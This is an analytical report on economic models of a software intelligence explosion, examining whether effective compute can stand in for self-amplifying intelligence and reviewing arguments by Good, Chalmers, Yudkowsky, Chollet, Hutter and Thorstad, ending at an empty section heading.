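# Effective compute as a measure of AI research labour, and whether it restates the idea of self-improving intelligence

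## How models of a software intelligence explosion work

A software intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress in which AI improves AI software while the stock of chips stays fixed. Software here means everything in an AI system apart from the hardware: training algorithms, data, code, and the tools that surround a finished model. I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965, when he argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one. Computer scientists were writing equations for it by 1985, and in the past few years economists and forecasters have built new models based on the economics of innovation. These models hold the stock of chips fixed because new hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction, whereas a company can use better software in its own research almost at once (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if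 automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*).

Every model of a software intelligence explosion needs a rule for how many more researchers' worth of work a company gets when its AI software improves. The usual rule is that research labour doubles whenever effective compute doubles, where effective compute is a measure that treats better training methods as if they were extra hardware. This rule is convenient, and the models' results depend heavily on it.

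Researchers build these models for different purposes. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, worries about regulation. Most proposals for governing AI rely on tracking chips, and Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) warns that fast software progress would soon make such measures out of date. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI trends, wants to know how soon much more capable systems could arrive and how much compute they would need. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) to estimate dates for milestones up to superintelligence. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, needs capability forecasts to assess risk. Academic economists ask when the feedback would spill into the whole economy. *When Does Automating AI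 Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes a simple simulation in which full automation of software research plus 5% automation in other sectors produces a mathematical singularity within six years.

### The quantities

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train or run a model. A training run of 10^25 operations uses ten times the compute of a run of 10^24.

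Training efficiency is how little compute it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. If last year's methods needed 1,000 chips for a month and this year's need 500, training efficiency has doubled. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2019 and 2026, better methods cut by a factor of 700 the compute needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, an early language model. That is roughly 2.5-fold a year, but the rate is not well known. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a much higher best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, partly because it includes the later stages of training.

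Effective compute is training compute multiplied by training efficiency. A company that trains with 10^25 operations, using methods ten times as efficient as some baseline, has 10^26 operations of effective compute. If a method's savings change with the size of the model, its efficiency figure holds only for the scale at which it was measured, and Epoch AI describes evidence that some methods' savings do change. In one set of experiments the transformer, the design behind current language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older kind of network in small training runs, and 26 times less in runs thirty times larger.

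Inference efficiency is how little compute it takes to run a trained model of a given ability. If a company's chips can run 1,000 copies of a model and better code halves the compute each copy needs, the same chips can run 2,000. Forethought estimates that training and inference efficiency each double about every six months, a compromise between a slower estimate for training and a faster one for inference.

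Research labour is the amount of work going into AI software, measured in researchers of a fixed quality. A thousand copies of a model, each doing the work of three such researchers, count as 3,000 researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could supply the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, provided that the models are as good as human experts and cost no more to run than today's. They divide the 10^13 tokens (fragments of words) that the chips can produce in a day by the roughly 500,000 tokens that a model uses to do a day of a human researcher's work.

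Full automation is the point at which AI can do every task in AI research that people now do. If people still do one task in a hundred, automation is not yet full, and that task may limit how fast the rest can proceed. Chan and colleagues say Anthropic reported that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. In the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, an AI that replaces a company's entire coding staff still leaves people to choose the experiments and interpret the results, and full automation comes only with a later system that matches the best human researcher at those tasks too. Many of the models measure time from full automation because the supply of research labour depends only on AI from then on.

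### The growth equation

The standard equation comes from the economist Charles Jones, who devised it in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

dA/dt = c × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is software efficiency, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. L is research labour, and the constant c only sets the units. The two Greek letters are the economic parameters, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses the traditional names for what they measure.

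λ (lambda) captures "stepping on toes". Researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and have to coordinate, so twice as many of them usually achieve less than twice as much. With λ at 0.7, doubling the staff multiplies progress by about 1.6. The equation applies that same factor to every doubling, however many millions of researchers are already at work, and Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this extrapolation implausible.

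β (beta) captures "fishing out": the easy ideas go first. Its effect is clearest in the growth rate of A, which comes from dividing both sides by A:

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

If L stays constant, the growth rate of A falls as A rises. With β at 1, a team that raised efficiency by 100% a year will raise it by only 50% a year once efficiency has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has likewise taken ever more research effort.

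The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If r is 1.4, doubling the input produces 1.4 doublings of efficiency, or a factor of about 2.6. The input is cumulative because technology builds on all previous work, so doubling the workforce does not immediately double the level of technology. Ord uses r for the whole exponent on A once software improvements feed back into research, so his values are not interchangeable with these. Estimates of r for AI software mostly fall somewhat above 1, with wide uncertainty in both directions.

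### Closing the loop

So far L could be people. After full automation it is AI, and its size depends on how good the software is:

L = k × A^θ

The constant k includes the fixed stock of chips. The exponent θ (theta) is the labour elasticity, which is the number of times AI research labour doubles when effective training compute doubles. With the amount of training compute fixed, effective compute rises at the same rate as training efficiency, so θ can be applied directly to A as an exponent. Doubling A doubles research labour if θ is 1 and quadruples it if θ is 2. If θ is 0.5, A has to double twice for research labour to double once.

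Putting this expression for L into the growth equation gives

dA/dt = c × k^λ × A^(1 + λθ − β)

and dividing by A again,

growth rate of A = c × k^λ × A^(λθ − β)

Everything now depends on the sign of λθ − β. If it is positive, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and each doubling of A comes sooner than the last. If it is zero, A grows at a steady exponential pace. If it is negative, A goes on rising but every doubling takes longer than the one before. The exponent is positive when λθ is greater than β, and dividing that by β gives the condition

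θ × r > 1

If A doubles once, research labour doubles θ times, and each doubling of research input produces r further doublings of A. One doubling of A therefore leads to θ × r more, and progress accelerates if this gain is above 1. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) offers human population as a precedent for such a loop. More people found more ways to grow food, which fed more people, and the time the population took to double fell from 1,100 years at the start of the common era to 40 years by the late twentieth century.

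Chan and colleagues work through an example for AI. They set λ to 1.40 and β to 1.01, averages of historical estimates from three areas of AI research, and θ to 1. The exponent is then 0.39, and each doubling of efficiency takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.6. Nine doublings, a 512-fold improvement, take about 17 months, and by the end progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

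If θ is 0.5 and all the other numbers stay the same, the exponent becomes 0.70 − 1.01, or −0.31. Each doubling then takes 24% longer than the one before, so the first three take 4.5, 5.6 and 6.9 months, and all nine take more than nine years. With these values of λ and β, the model produces an intelligence explosion if θ is above about 0.72 and a gradual slowdown if it is below, even though the difficulty of research is the same in both cases.

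The exact month figures are doubtful. A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the staff more than doubles the output, which is the opposite of the stepping-on-toes effect, and Ord describes λ as at most 1. The equation also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, and any shortage of data. Taken literally, the accelerating case reaches infinite efficiency after about 19 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this would happen, and argues that it could not, for the neglected reason that each trip round the loop takes time. If every new generation of AI needs a training run of fixed length, efficiency can still grow explosively, but it cannot reach infinity by any particular date. So progress accelerates for as long as θ × r > 1, but the condition does not determine how far the acceleration would go.

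### Where published models put θ

Few of these models include an explicit θ that a reader could dispute. Most set it to 1 or define A so that θ disappears.

Chan and colleagues set θ to 1 and consider two kinds of progress separately. If all the progress is in inference efficiency, a θ of 1 follows almost directly, because halving the compute that each automated researcher needs lets the same chips run twice as many. If all of it is in training efficiency, the company gets a more capable model rather than more models, and somebody has to decide how many researchers the extra capability is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number rises in proportion, and call this assumption "potentially questionable". It could be wrong in either direction. They suggest that it may be too low, since an enormous number of mediocre researchers might never do the work of one genius.

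The other approach is to build the conversion into the unit of measurement. Davidson and colleagues count software as having "doubled" whenever an improvement helps research as much as a doubling of inference efficiency would, which makes θ equal to 1 by definition. But someone still has to judge how many of these doublings a given gain in training efficiency is worth. Other models don't need this judgement, because A stands for computational efficiency alone and labour is simply compute multiplied by A. Ord objects that the resulting model is not really a model of an intelligence explosion. He prefers the term "labour explosion" and regards the model as something of a lower bound, since an AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

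Cunningham and colleagues are the exception. Their condition for acceleration multiplies three factors: the return to research, the response of research effort to AI capability, and the response of capability to training efficiency. The last two together play roughly the same role as θ, although "research effort" also includes people and the compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues consider the response of research effort to AI capability the hardest factor to measure. Two METR researchers worked on the paper, and METR likewise says the most uncertain relationship in it is how better models affect the rate of algorithmic progress.

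Chan and colleagues also point out a further difficulty with setting θ to 1. Existing estimates of r for AI research use training efficiency, but the proportional link between efficiency and the number of researchers is well established only for inference efficiency. A model that combines the two measures returns using training efficiency, then uses inference efficiency to complete the feedback loop. Connecting them requires a value for θ, which the rest of this report examines.

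## The older argument that intelligence can improve itself

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, wrote about an "explosion" in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), six years before the article that made the idea known. He expected people to have a sufficiently capable machine design a better one, and then to hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines.

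Good's 1965 article, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any person could. If people designed the ultraintelligent machine, then it could design a machine better than itself. The same reasoning applies to the new machine and to its successors. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, that human intelligence would be left far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000.

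The first round of this loop almost follows from the definition, but the later rounds do not, because the definition compares the first machine only with people. For the loop to continue, each machine has to be a better designer than the one that designed it. Good's short passage contains no argument for that, or for how large each gain would be.

### The proportionality thesis

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restates the argument to make each assumption explicit. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++, unless something such as a disaster or a ban prevents systems from using their abilities.

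The last of these steps comes from Good. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, AI₀ its creator, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. If AI₁ and each system after it can create one at least δ more intelligent than itself, then AI₁ creates AI₂, AI₂ creates AI₃, and the chain eventually reaches AI++.

Each step relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each system can design another that is 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence increases a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gain halves with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

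Chalmers considers such diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion. In a brief counterargument, he says he expects designers who are 10% more capable to make breakthroughs worth more than 10%. He points out that a fairly small advantage in design ability over an average person allowed Turing to design a computer, when the average person would have designed nothing important. He also narrows the thesis, which only has to hold for one class of systems, one value of δ and perhaps a hundred generations, provided that a hundred gains of that size are enough for superintelligence.

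Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", which the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. If AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, they then think twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months. Solomonoff also discussed a "population explosion", a rapid rise in the number of AI researchers. Chalmers does not count extra speed alone as extra intelligence. Ord's term "labour explosion" rests on a similar distinction, so that distinction is at least as old as Chalmers's paper.

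### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) turned the thesis into a quantitative question. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks about the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional thinking an AI gets back when it uses its thinking to obtain more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms.

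He illustrates the question with a nuclear reactor, though he does not claim that intelligence behaves like uranium. In a reactor, each neutron leads to an average of k new neutrons. In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Most of that time was spent waiting for a small share of neutrons that emerge late. Without them, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same k. The pace therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as on k.

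Yudkowsky sets out three possibilities for AI:

- **k below 1.** Performance rises only with the logarithm of the effort, because most search problems get exponentially harder. If a million units of work bring a return of 6 units, and the AI reinvests those 6, its return rises to about 6.000003. The process fizzles out.
- **k slightly above 1.** AI behaves like the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades. No single AI matters much, and growth speeds up gradually as AI takes over more of the work.
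- **k far above 1.** AI improves explosively. Yudkowsky's evidence is that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He adds that people have never been able to use their inventions to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could do the equivalent. He describes this account of evolution as heavily oversimplified.

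In the growth equation, the product θ × r plays much the same role as k. However, a reactor's chain reaction dies down when k is below 1, whereas software keeps improving, though more and more slowly, when θ × r is below 1.

Yudkowsky's k also covers every kind of reinvestment. An AI that buys hardware to run more copies of itself raises k, and so does one that discovers a better way to think, so a high k would not be enough to show that intelligence was increasing itself. Yudkowsky recognises this difference when he sets aside an economic model by Robin Hanson, in which computers run large numbers of simulated human workers, because it includes no agent smarter than any existing person.

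### Four claims in the argument

Good, Chalmers and Yudkowsky all need some version of four claims:

1. **The ranking claim:** systems can be ranked on one quantity, such as intelligence.
2. **The design claim:** a system with more of that quantity is better at producing systems with more of it.
3. **The proportion claim:** the gain is at least proportionate, so that 10% more in the designer brings at least 10% more in what it can design.
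4. **The range claim:** this remains true for long enough to take AI far beyond human level.

The claims can fail separately. Chess programs have precise ratings, but a program that plays better chess is no better at writing chess programs, so the ranking claim holds and the design claim fails. A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions for the machine, and it can make itself faster by compiling its own code. Compiling the same code again with the faster version gains nothing, so the improvement stops after one round and the range claim fails. Chalmers's proportionality thesis combines the design and proportion claims, and the word "always" in it adds the range claim.

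### Doing without general intelligence

Many people doubt that any single property deserves the name "intelligence", but Chalmers shows that the argument doesn't need one. It needs only a self-amplifying capacity that is correlated with abilities we care about, and people who can build systems with more of that capacity than they have themselves. A capacity is self-amplifying if an increase in it brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems that have it. Chalmers suggests programming as the self-amplifying capacity and some kind of reasoning as the correlated ability.

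His formal version is short. Let G(a) be a positive number that measures how much of the capacity system a has, and let G′(a) be the highest G of any system that a is able to create. The capacity is self-amplifying if G′ is greater than G for people, and if the following holds for any two later systems in the chain with G(a) greater than G(b):

G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b)

Chalmers calls this relation "strict tracking". If people can build a system with δ times their own G, that system can build one with at least δ times its G, and so on. Reaching a hundred times the human level takes log 100 / log δ generations.

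The correlated ability we care about, H, can follow G much more loosely. The argument only requires that H reach any given level once G is large enough. Even if H rises by only one point each time G rises tenfold, an explosion in G will still take H past any level. But if G′ rose that slowly with G, there would be no explosion.

In this version, the ranking claim has to hold for only one ability, and the range claim has to cover only the generations needed to reach the level in question. The design and proportion claims must be as strong as before, and the correlation is an extra requirement. Chalmers finds the correlation more plausible for scientific ability than for happiness, and warns that abilities that correlate in people may not correlate in AI systems. He adds that G could bring the ability to create systems with H rather than H itself, so better designers might build happier systems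 without being happier themselves.

### Could effective compute be the self-amplifying capacity?

Effective compute gives every trained model a positive number, as Chalmers requires of G. But he also requires that one system have a higher G than another exactly when it has more of the ability. Effective compute does not always meet that condition, because it measures what went into the training. If a company trains one model on chess games and another on computer code, with the same compute and equally efficient methods, the two models have the same effective compute but quite different abilities.

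This difficulty is smaller among similar models. When a company trains models on similar data for similar purposes, more effective compute should usually mean more ability, so the ranking claim is plausible for these models. Chalmers allows his argument to be restricted to one class of systems, and the definition of training efficiency already refers to a given level of ability.

The proportion claim is harder to satisfy because it compares ratios, and a doubling of effective compute does not show how much better a model is at research. Similarly, hours of practice may rank a piano teacher's pupils fairly well, but nobody could calculate from them how many beginners one advanced pupil is worth.

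Suppose each generation of AI does research for a fixed period on fixed chips and multiplies effective compute by some factor. Strict tracking requires a model with more effective compute to achieve at least as large a factor as a model with less. In the growth equation, this happens exactly when θ × r is at least 1, so the test for self-amplification is essentially the test for accelerating progress.

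So a modeller who sets θ to 1 and r above 1 has assumed the design and proportion claims for effective compute. Whether that amounts to assuming that *intelligence* can increase itself depends on why research labour rises, because the chips could run more copies of the same system without any individual system becoming a better designer.

### Objections and replies

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, attacked the ranking claim in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that intelligence is always specific to a body, an environment and a set of problems. He suggested that a human brain placed in an octopus might not survive more than a few days, because it is adapted to hands and a human face. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems.

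Yudkowsky answered Chollet passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). In response to the theorem, he argues that most possible problems are pure noise, unlike the real world. He gives the example of a simple rule that predicts coin tosses from past results. After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives heads a probability of about two thirds. It works for a coin with any bias, and loses very little if the coin is fair. A person can also spot a repeating pattern that the rule would miss, such as heads, tails, tails, so a person is the more general predictor.

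This is a good answer to the theorem, but it does not prove that all systems fall on a single scale. One system may be better at mathematics and another at planning. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* uses this point to argue against the common assumption that all intelligent beings can be roughly ranked from less to more intelligent. The objection does not defeat Chalmers's version, which needs only one capacity, but such uneven strengths make his correlation less certain.

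Chollet disputed the design claim by arguing that AI is the work of a whole civilisation, with its books, computers and generations of researchers, and that a superhuman AI would be just one more contributor. If a better brain were enough, he argued, people with exceptionally high IQs would already have exceptional power over the world. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky says human brains are so alike that the differences between people reveal little about what a different kind of mind could do. His example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about it.

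AlphaGo Zero is weaker evidence about AI research than about Go. A program can play millions of games against itself and learn immediately who won, whereas an AI researcher often has to use scarce compute to find out whether an idea works. Chollet's point is also a stronger objection to Good's lone machine than to recent models, in which millions of AI researchers work together and build on one another's results, already something like a civilisation.

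Chollet also disputed the proportion and range claims, arguing that self-improving systems meet bottlenecks and that science has advanced at a roughly constant pace. Yudkowsky replied that the world economy has grown exponentially despite its bottlenecks. He broadly agreed about recent science, but blamed human bureaucracy. Partly because experiments would still take time, he also guessed that making AI researchers think 1,000 times faster might speed up progress only 50 times, which would be enormous but far from proportionate.

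In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012), a computer scientist known for his mathematical theory of intelligence, accepts most of Chalmers's analysis but doubts that it is clear what would explode. He imagines a society of simulated people. If their whole world runs faster, they notice no difference, but people outside can no longer follow the activity, which may look like noise. If the extra compute is used only to add inhabitants, each one's intelligence stays bounded. The larger society might invent things faster, and might even count as a single, more intelligent organism, but Hutter does not take that for granted.

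Hutter finds an intelligence explosion implausible if compute is fixed, even if algorithms improve. This is the case that models of a software intelligence explosion describe. He wrote before most of the progress in modern AI, and the gains in training efficiency since 2019 show that algorithms had more room to improve than one might have guessed, but not that they can keep improving at an accelerating rate.

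Hutter also doubts the range claim. His theory defines a system's intelligence as its average performance across all environments, with more weight on simple ones, and this score cannot exceed 1. An ideal agent called AIXI has the highest score, but no computer could run it. Because the score is bounded, it could not even serve as H, the loosely correlated ability in Chalmers's argument. Replacing the score I with 1/(1 − I) would let the numbers go to infinity, but Hutter thinks that in a case like chess this would be a mathematical trick and not a real explosion.

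But a ceiling matters little if it is far above us, and Hutter doubts that people are near it. Yudkowsky responds to disputes over definitions by arguing that they cannot change what a machine can do, so if an AI can invent powerful technologies, it hardly matters whether anyone calls it intelligent. That is a fair answer to whether AI could become dangerous or useful, but it is less helpful to a modeller, who has to put some quantity into the equation.

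The philosopher David Thorstad grants the ranking claim for the sake of argument and concentrates on growth. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that a long period of accelerating growth is an extraordinary claim, and that its defenders have not provided the evidence it needs. His reasons for doubt are mostly about the proportion and range claims:

- **Ideas get harder to find.** In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it led to fewer than one, after adjusting for inflation.
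- **One bottleneck can hold everything back.** If nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth stays the same, the whole process is only ten times as fast.
- **Physical limits end most rapid growth.** Transistors, for example, are approaching the size of atoms.
- **Ability rises more slowly than computing power.** The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in compute have brought only linear gains on the usual measures.

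Thorstad also objects that Chalmers's example of Turing is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that returns stay high. His second objection is that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, which is a problem for the design claim as well. Chalmers could avoid the confusion by making design ability the self-amplifying capacity, but he would still have only one example.

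The recent models address part of this criticism, since β allows for the growing difficulty of research and there are now estimates of r. But the equation holds β constant however far software advances, so the range claim is still an assumption. Human population, which Davidson and colleagues use as a precedent for accelerating growth, is also one of Thorstad's cautionary examples. In 1960 a well-known model predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

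Thorstad's remark about scaling laws applies most directly to effective compute. These laws describe how a model's prediction error falls as developers increase its size, data or training compute, and Thorstad notes that the improvement is usually less than proportionate. This counts against assuming that twice the compute makes a model twice as good. But the proportion claim is about the ability to do AI research, and a small fall in prediction error could bring a much larger gain in that ability, or hardly any.

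## Efficiency gains that only add more AI researchers

One version of the feedback loop can run without any AI becoming more intelligent. Suppose a company has a model that can do everything its researchers do, and never trains a better one. Copies of the model work only on inference efficiency, and each time efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many copies to work on the next doubling.

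Research labour then follows from arithmetic:

L = C × A

C is the compute that runs AI researchers, and A is inference efficiency, scaled so that one unit of compute supports one researcher when A is 1. With 10,000 units of compute, the company has 10,000 researchers at the start and 80,000 after A doubles three times. The labour elasticity θ is exactly 1.

Chan and colleagues consider two cases. In the first, where efficiency gains only add more AI researchers, progress accelerates whenever r is above 1. But this r is for inference efficiency, and they say nobody knows how close it is to the existing estimates of r for training efficiency.

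Ord sees why modellers like this formula, which lets them avoid deciding how to measure intelligence. But it describes only what he calls a labour explosion, so someone still has to model an intelligence explosion.

Ord treats the labour explosion as something of a lower bound on progress, since a company that can also make its AI more intelligent should do at least as well as one that can't. But if extra copies are worth less than the formula implies, progress could be slower than this bound.

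### How many researchers the chips could run

Chan and colleagues' estimate of about 20 million AI researchers assumes that a day of research takes 500,000 tokens. Models produced that many on average in runs of up to eight hours on a benchmark of AI research tasks. Chan and colleagues think the true number could be from 50,000 to 5 million, so the estimate of researchers could be ten times too low or too high.

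The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), where the estimated number of workers depends heavily on how many tokens count as a day's work. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 generated about 19 trillion tokens a day. People think at around 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in a working day, and at that rate GPT-5's output would equal that of 80 million workers. But on software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, which implies only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two approaches gave Epoch AI a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It applied this estimate only to tasks that AI could already do.

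A token count doesn't measure the quality of research. A model that has produced 500,000 tokens is counted as one researcher working for a day, whether or not it has done a day's worth of good research. Chan and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the AI systems are already experts and need no more compute to run than today's systems. If an expert system needed a hundred times as much compute for each day of work, the same total compute would support 200,000 researchers instead of 20 million.

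The cost of a researcher's worth of work may not be fixed. METR (2026) proposes measuring an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI agents on a research task. Its example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as efficiently as possible, in which each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. An agent may be more cost-effective than people on a small budget but less so on a large one, so the number of researchers that a set of chips can replace depends on how hard the problem is.

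Errors in the workforce estimate change the speed of progress but not whether it accelerates. With λ at 0.7, a workforce one tenth the size makes progress about a fifth as fast. Acceleration depends on how labour changes when efficiency doubles, and the simple formula for that relies on three further assumptions.

### AI that can replace every researcher

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the first of these assumptions into their equation for labour:

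L = H + A × K_inf / c

H is the number of human researchers, K_inf is the compute available for running AI, and c is the compute one AI researcher needs when A is 1. The formula adds people and AI systems together, which makes sense only if an AI can replace any researcher. Whitfill and Wu suppose that such an AI arrives on a certain date and ask what happens next.

Their equation is a special case of a more general one:

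L = Z(H, A × K_inf, A × K_train)

Here A is the efficiency of both training and running. The second term determines how many AI systems the company can run, and the third, effective training compute, determines how good they are. Nobody knows the shape of the function Z, but it becomes the simple sum only once the third term is large enough for AI to do everything a researcher does. In the copies channel, the third term then stays fixed while the second grows. Whitfill and Wu note in a footnote that explosive growth in A implies explosive growth in the number of AIs, but that their intelligence explodes only if we also assume that it rises without limit as effective training compute increases.

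Before AI reaches that level, people still do a share α of the tasks. A simple form for Z, common in economics, is then

L = H^α × (A × K_inf / c)^(1−α)

If the human staff stays the same size, doubling A multiplies labour by 2^(1−α), so θ is 1 − α. When people do half the tasks, θ is 0.5. With the values of λ and β in Chan and colleagues' example, progress accelerates only if θ is above about 0.72, so AI would have to do more than about 72% of the tasks.

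Even that is generous, because this form allows enough AI labour on some tasks to make up for any shortage of people on the others. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, use the same form for the whole economy and find that automating only 13% of tasks in every sector could make growth explosive. They acknowledge that the form assumes there are no bottlenecks. Where bottlenecks exist, each additional AI worker adds less than the one before, and the growth AI causes trails off. Charles Jones, who devised the growth equation, and Christopher Tonetti study this problem under the name "weak links" in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026).

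Davidson and colleagues reply that growth could still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. That may be so, but the growth would then depend on AI becoming able to do things it could not do before, rather than on running more copies.

Current agents seem to have weak links of this kind. When the AI company Prime Intellect set agents to work on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, they were very good at searching through settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed records set by people to keep improving. More copies of the same agents would search more settings, but might still need a person to come up with the next idea. It is hard to say how general this weakness is. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which covers 153 runs by 18 models on the same speedrun, says that convincing evaluations of autonomous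 research are still lacking.

### Cheaper copies of the same quality

Inference efficiency is, by definition, measured between models of equal ability, so a true doubling does not reduce quality. However, it is hard to know when a true doubling has happened.

Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of reaching a given benchmark score, such as GPT-4's score on a mathematics test, has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score and the test. Part of that fall came from better hardware. At those rates, a workforce of AI researchers would grow a hundredfold in between eight months and just over two years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

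Abilities became between 9 and 900 times cheaper in a year, depending on the ability, so there is no single rate of efficiency growth, and it is not obvious which rate applies to research. A small, cheap model may match an older one on a mathematics test but be worse at noticing a flaw in an experiment. Chan and colleagues themselves note that success on benchmarks may not produce real gains in productivity.

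A modest loss of quality would lower θ substantially. If each apparent doubling of efficiency also makes every copy 18% less productive at research, labour rises by a factor of about 1.64 instead of 2. θ then falls to about 0.71, just below the level needed for progress to accelerate in Chan and colleagues' example. Smaller shortfalls can combine to reduce θ by a similar amount. If people still do a tenth of the tasks and each doubling lowers quality by 10%, θ is about 0.76.

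There is no strong reason to expect such a steady loss. A company that depended on its AI researchers would also test cheaper versions on real research before switching to them. But those tests would measure research ability directly, which published efficiency figures rarely do.

### Whether millions of equal researchers stay useful

A company that doubles everything it uses to make shoes can make at least twice as many. But a second copy of the same discovery is worth almost nothing, so extra researchers help only if somebody can divide the work into different useful parts and combine the results.

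The growth equation handles this with λ, which applies the same penalty to every doubling of the workforce and so gives strange results for very large workforces. If 20 million AI researchers replaced 5,000 people and λ were 0.7, progress would be about 330 times as fast according to the equation. A year's progress would then take little more than a day, even though a single training run for a leading model can take three months.

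Trammell (2026), Epoch AI's head of economics, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that there is a ceiling on how much research effort a field can use at any given time. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Trammell calls tools that raise this ceiling "parallelization technology", and gives Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents as an example.

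In AI research, the ceiling has two main causes, apart from any shortage of compute for experiments. The first is that some work has to happen in order. The later steps of a training run need the results of the earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't shorten any of them. The second is that a million researchers have to coordinate to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and divide the promising ideas among themselves.

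AI researchers can coordinate more easily than human ones. A new copy starts with everything the others know, and can read their code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together, but that number would still be limited.

Copies also tend to make the same mistakes, more so than the members of a human team. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He thinks companies could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones by training their members differently. That would improve the teams, but their members would no longer be identical copies, and greater inference efficiency alone would not produce this variety.

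Acceleration depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it keeps pace with research labour, the standard result stands. If it rises somewhat more slowly, an explosion can still happen, but it will be slower. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. Once the ceiling is the limiting factor, its response to better software replaces θ in the growth equation. In Chan and colleagues' example, the ceiling would have to rise by about 65% or more with each doubling of efficiency.

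Nobody knows whether it would, and Trammell says researchers have barely studied the question. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time, to find the group size at which extra agents begin to duplicate work. He doesn't conclude that the ceiling will prevent an explosion, or even necessarily delay one. But his argument weakens the case for treating the labour explosion as a lower bound, since past growth rates come from workforces thousands of times smaller.

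### What replaces the claims about intelligence

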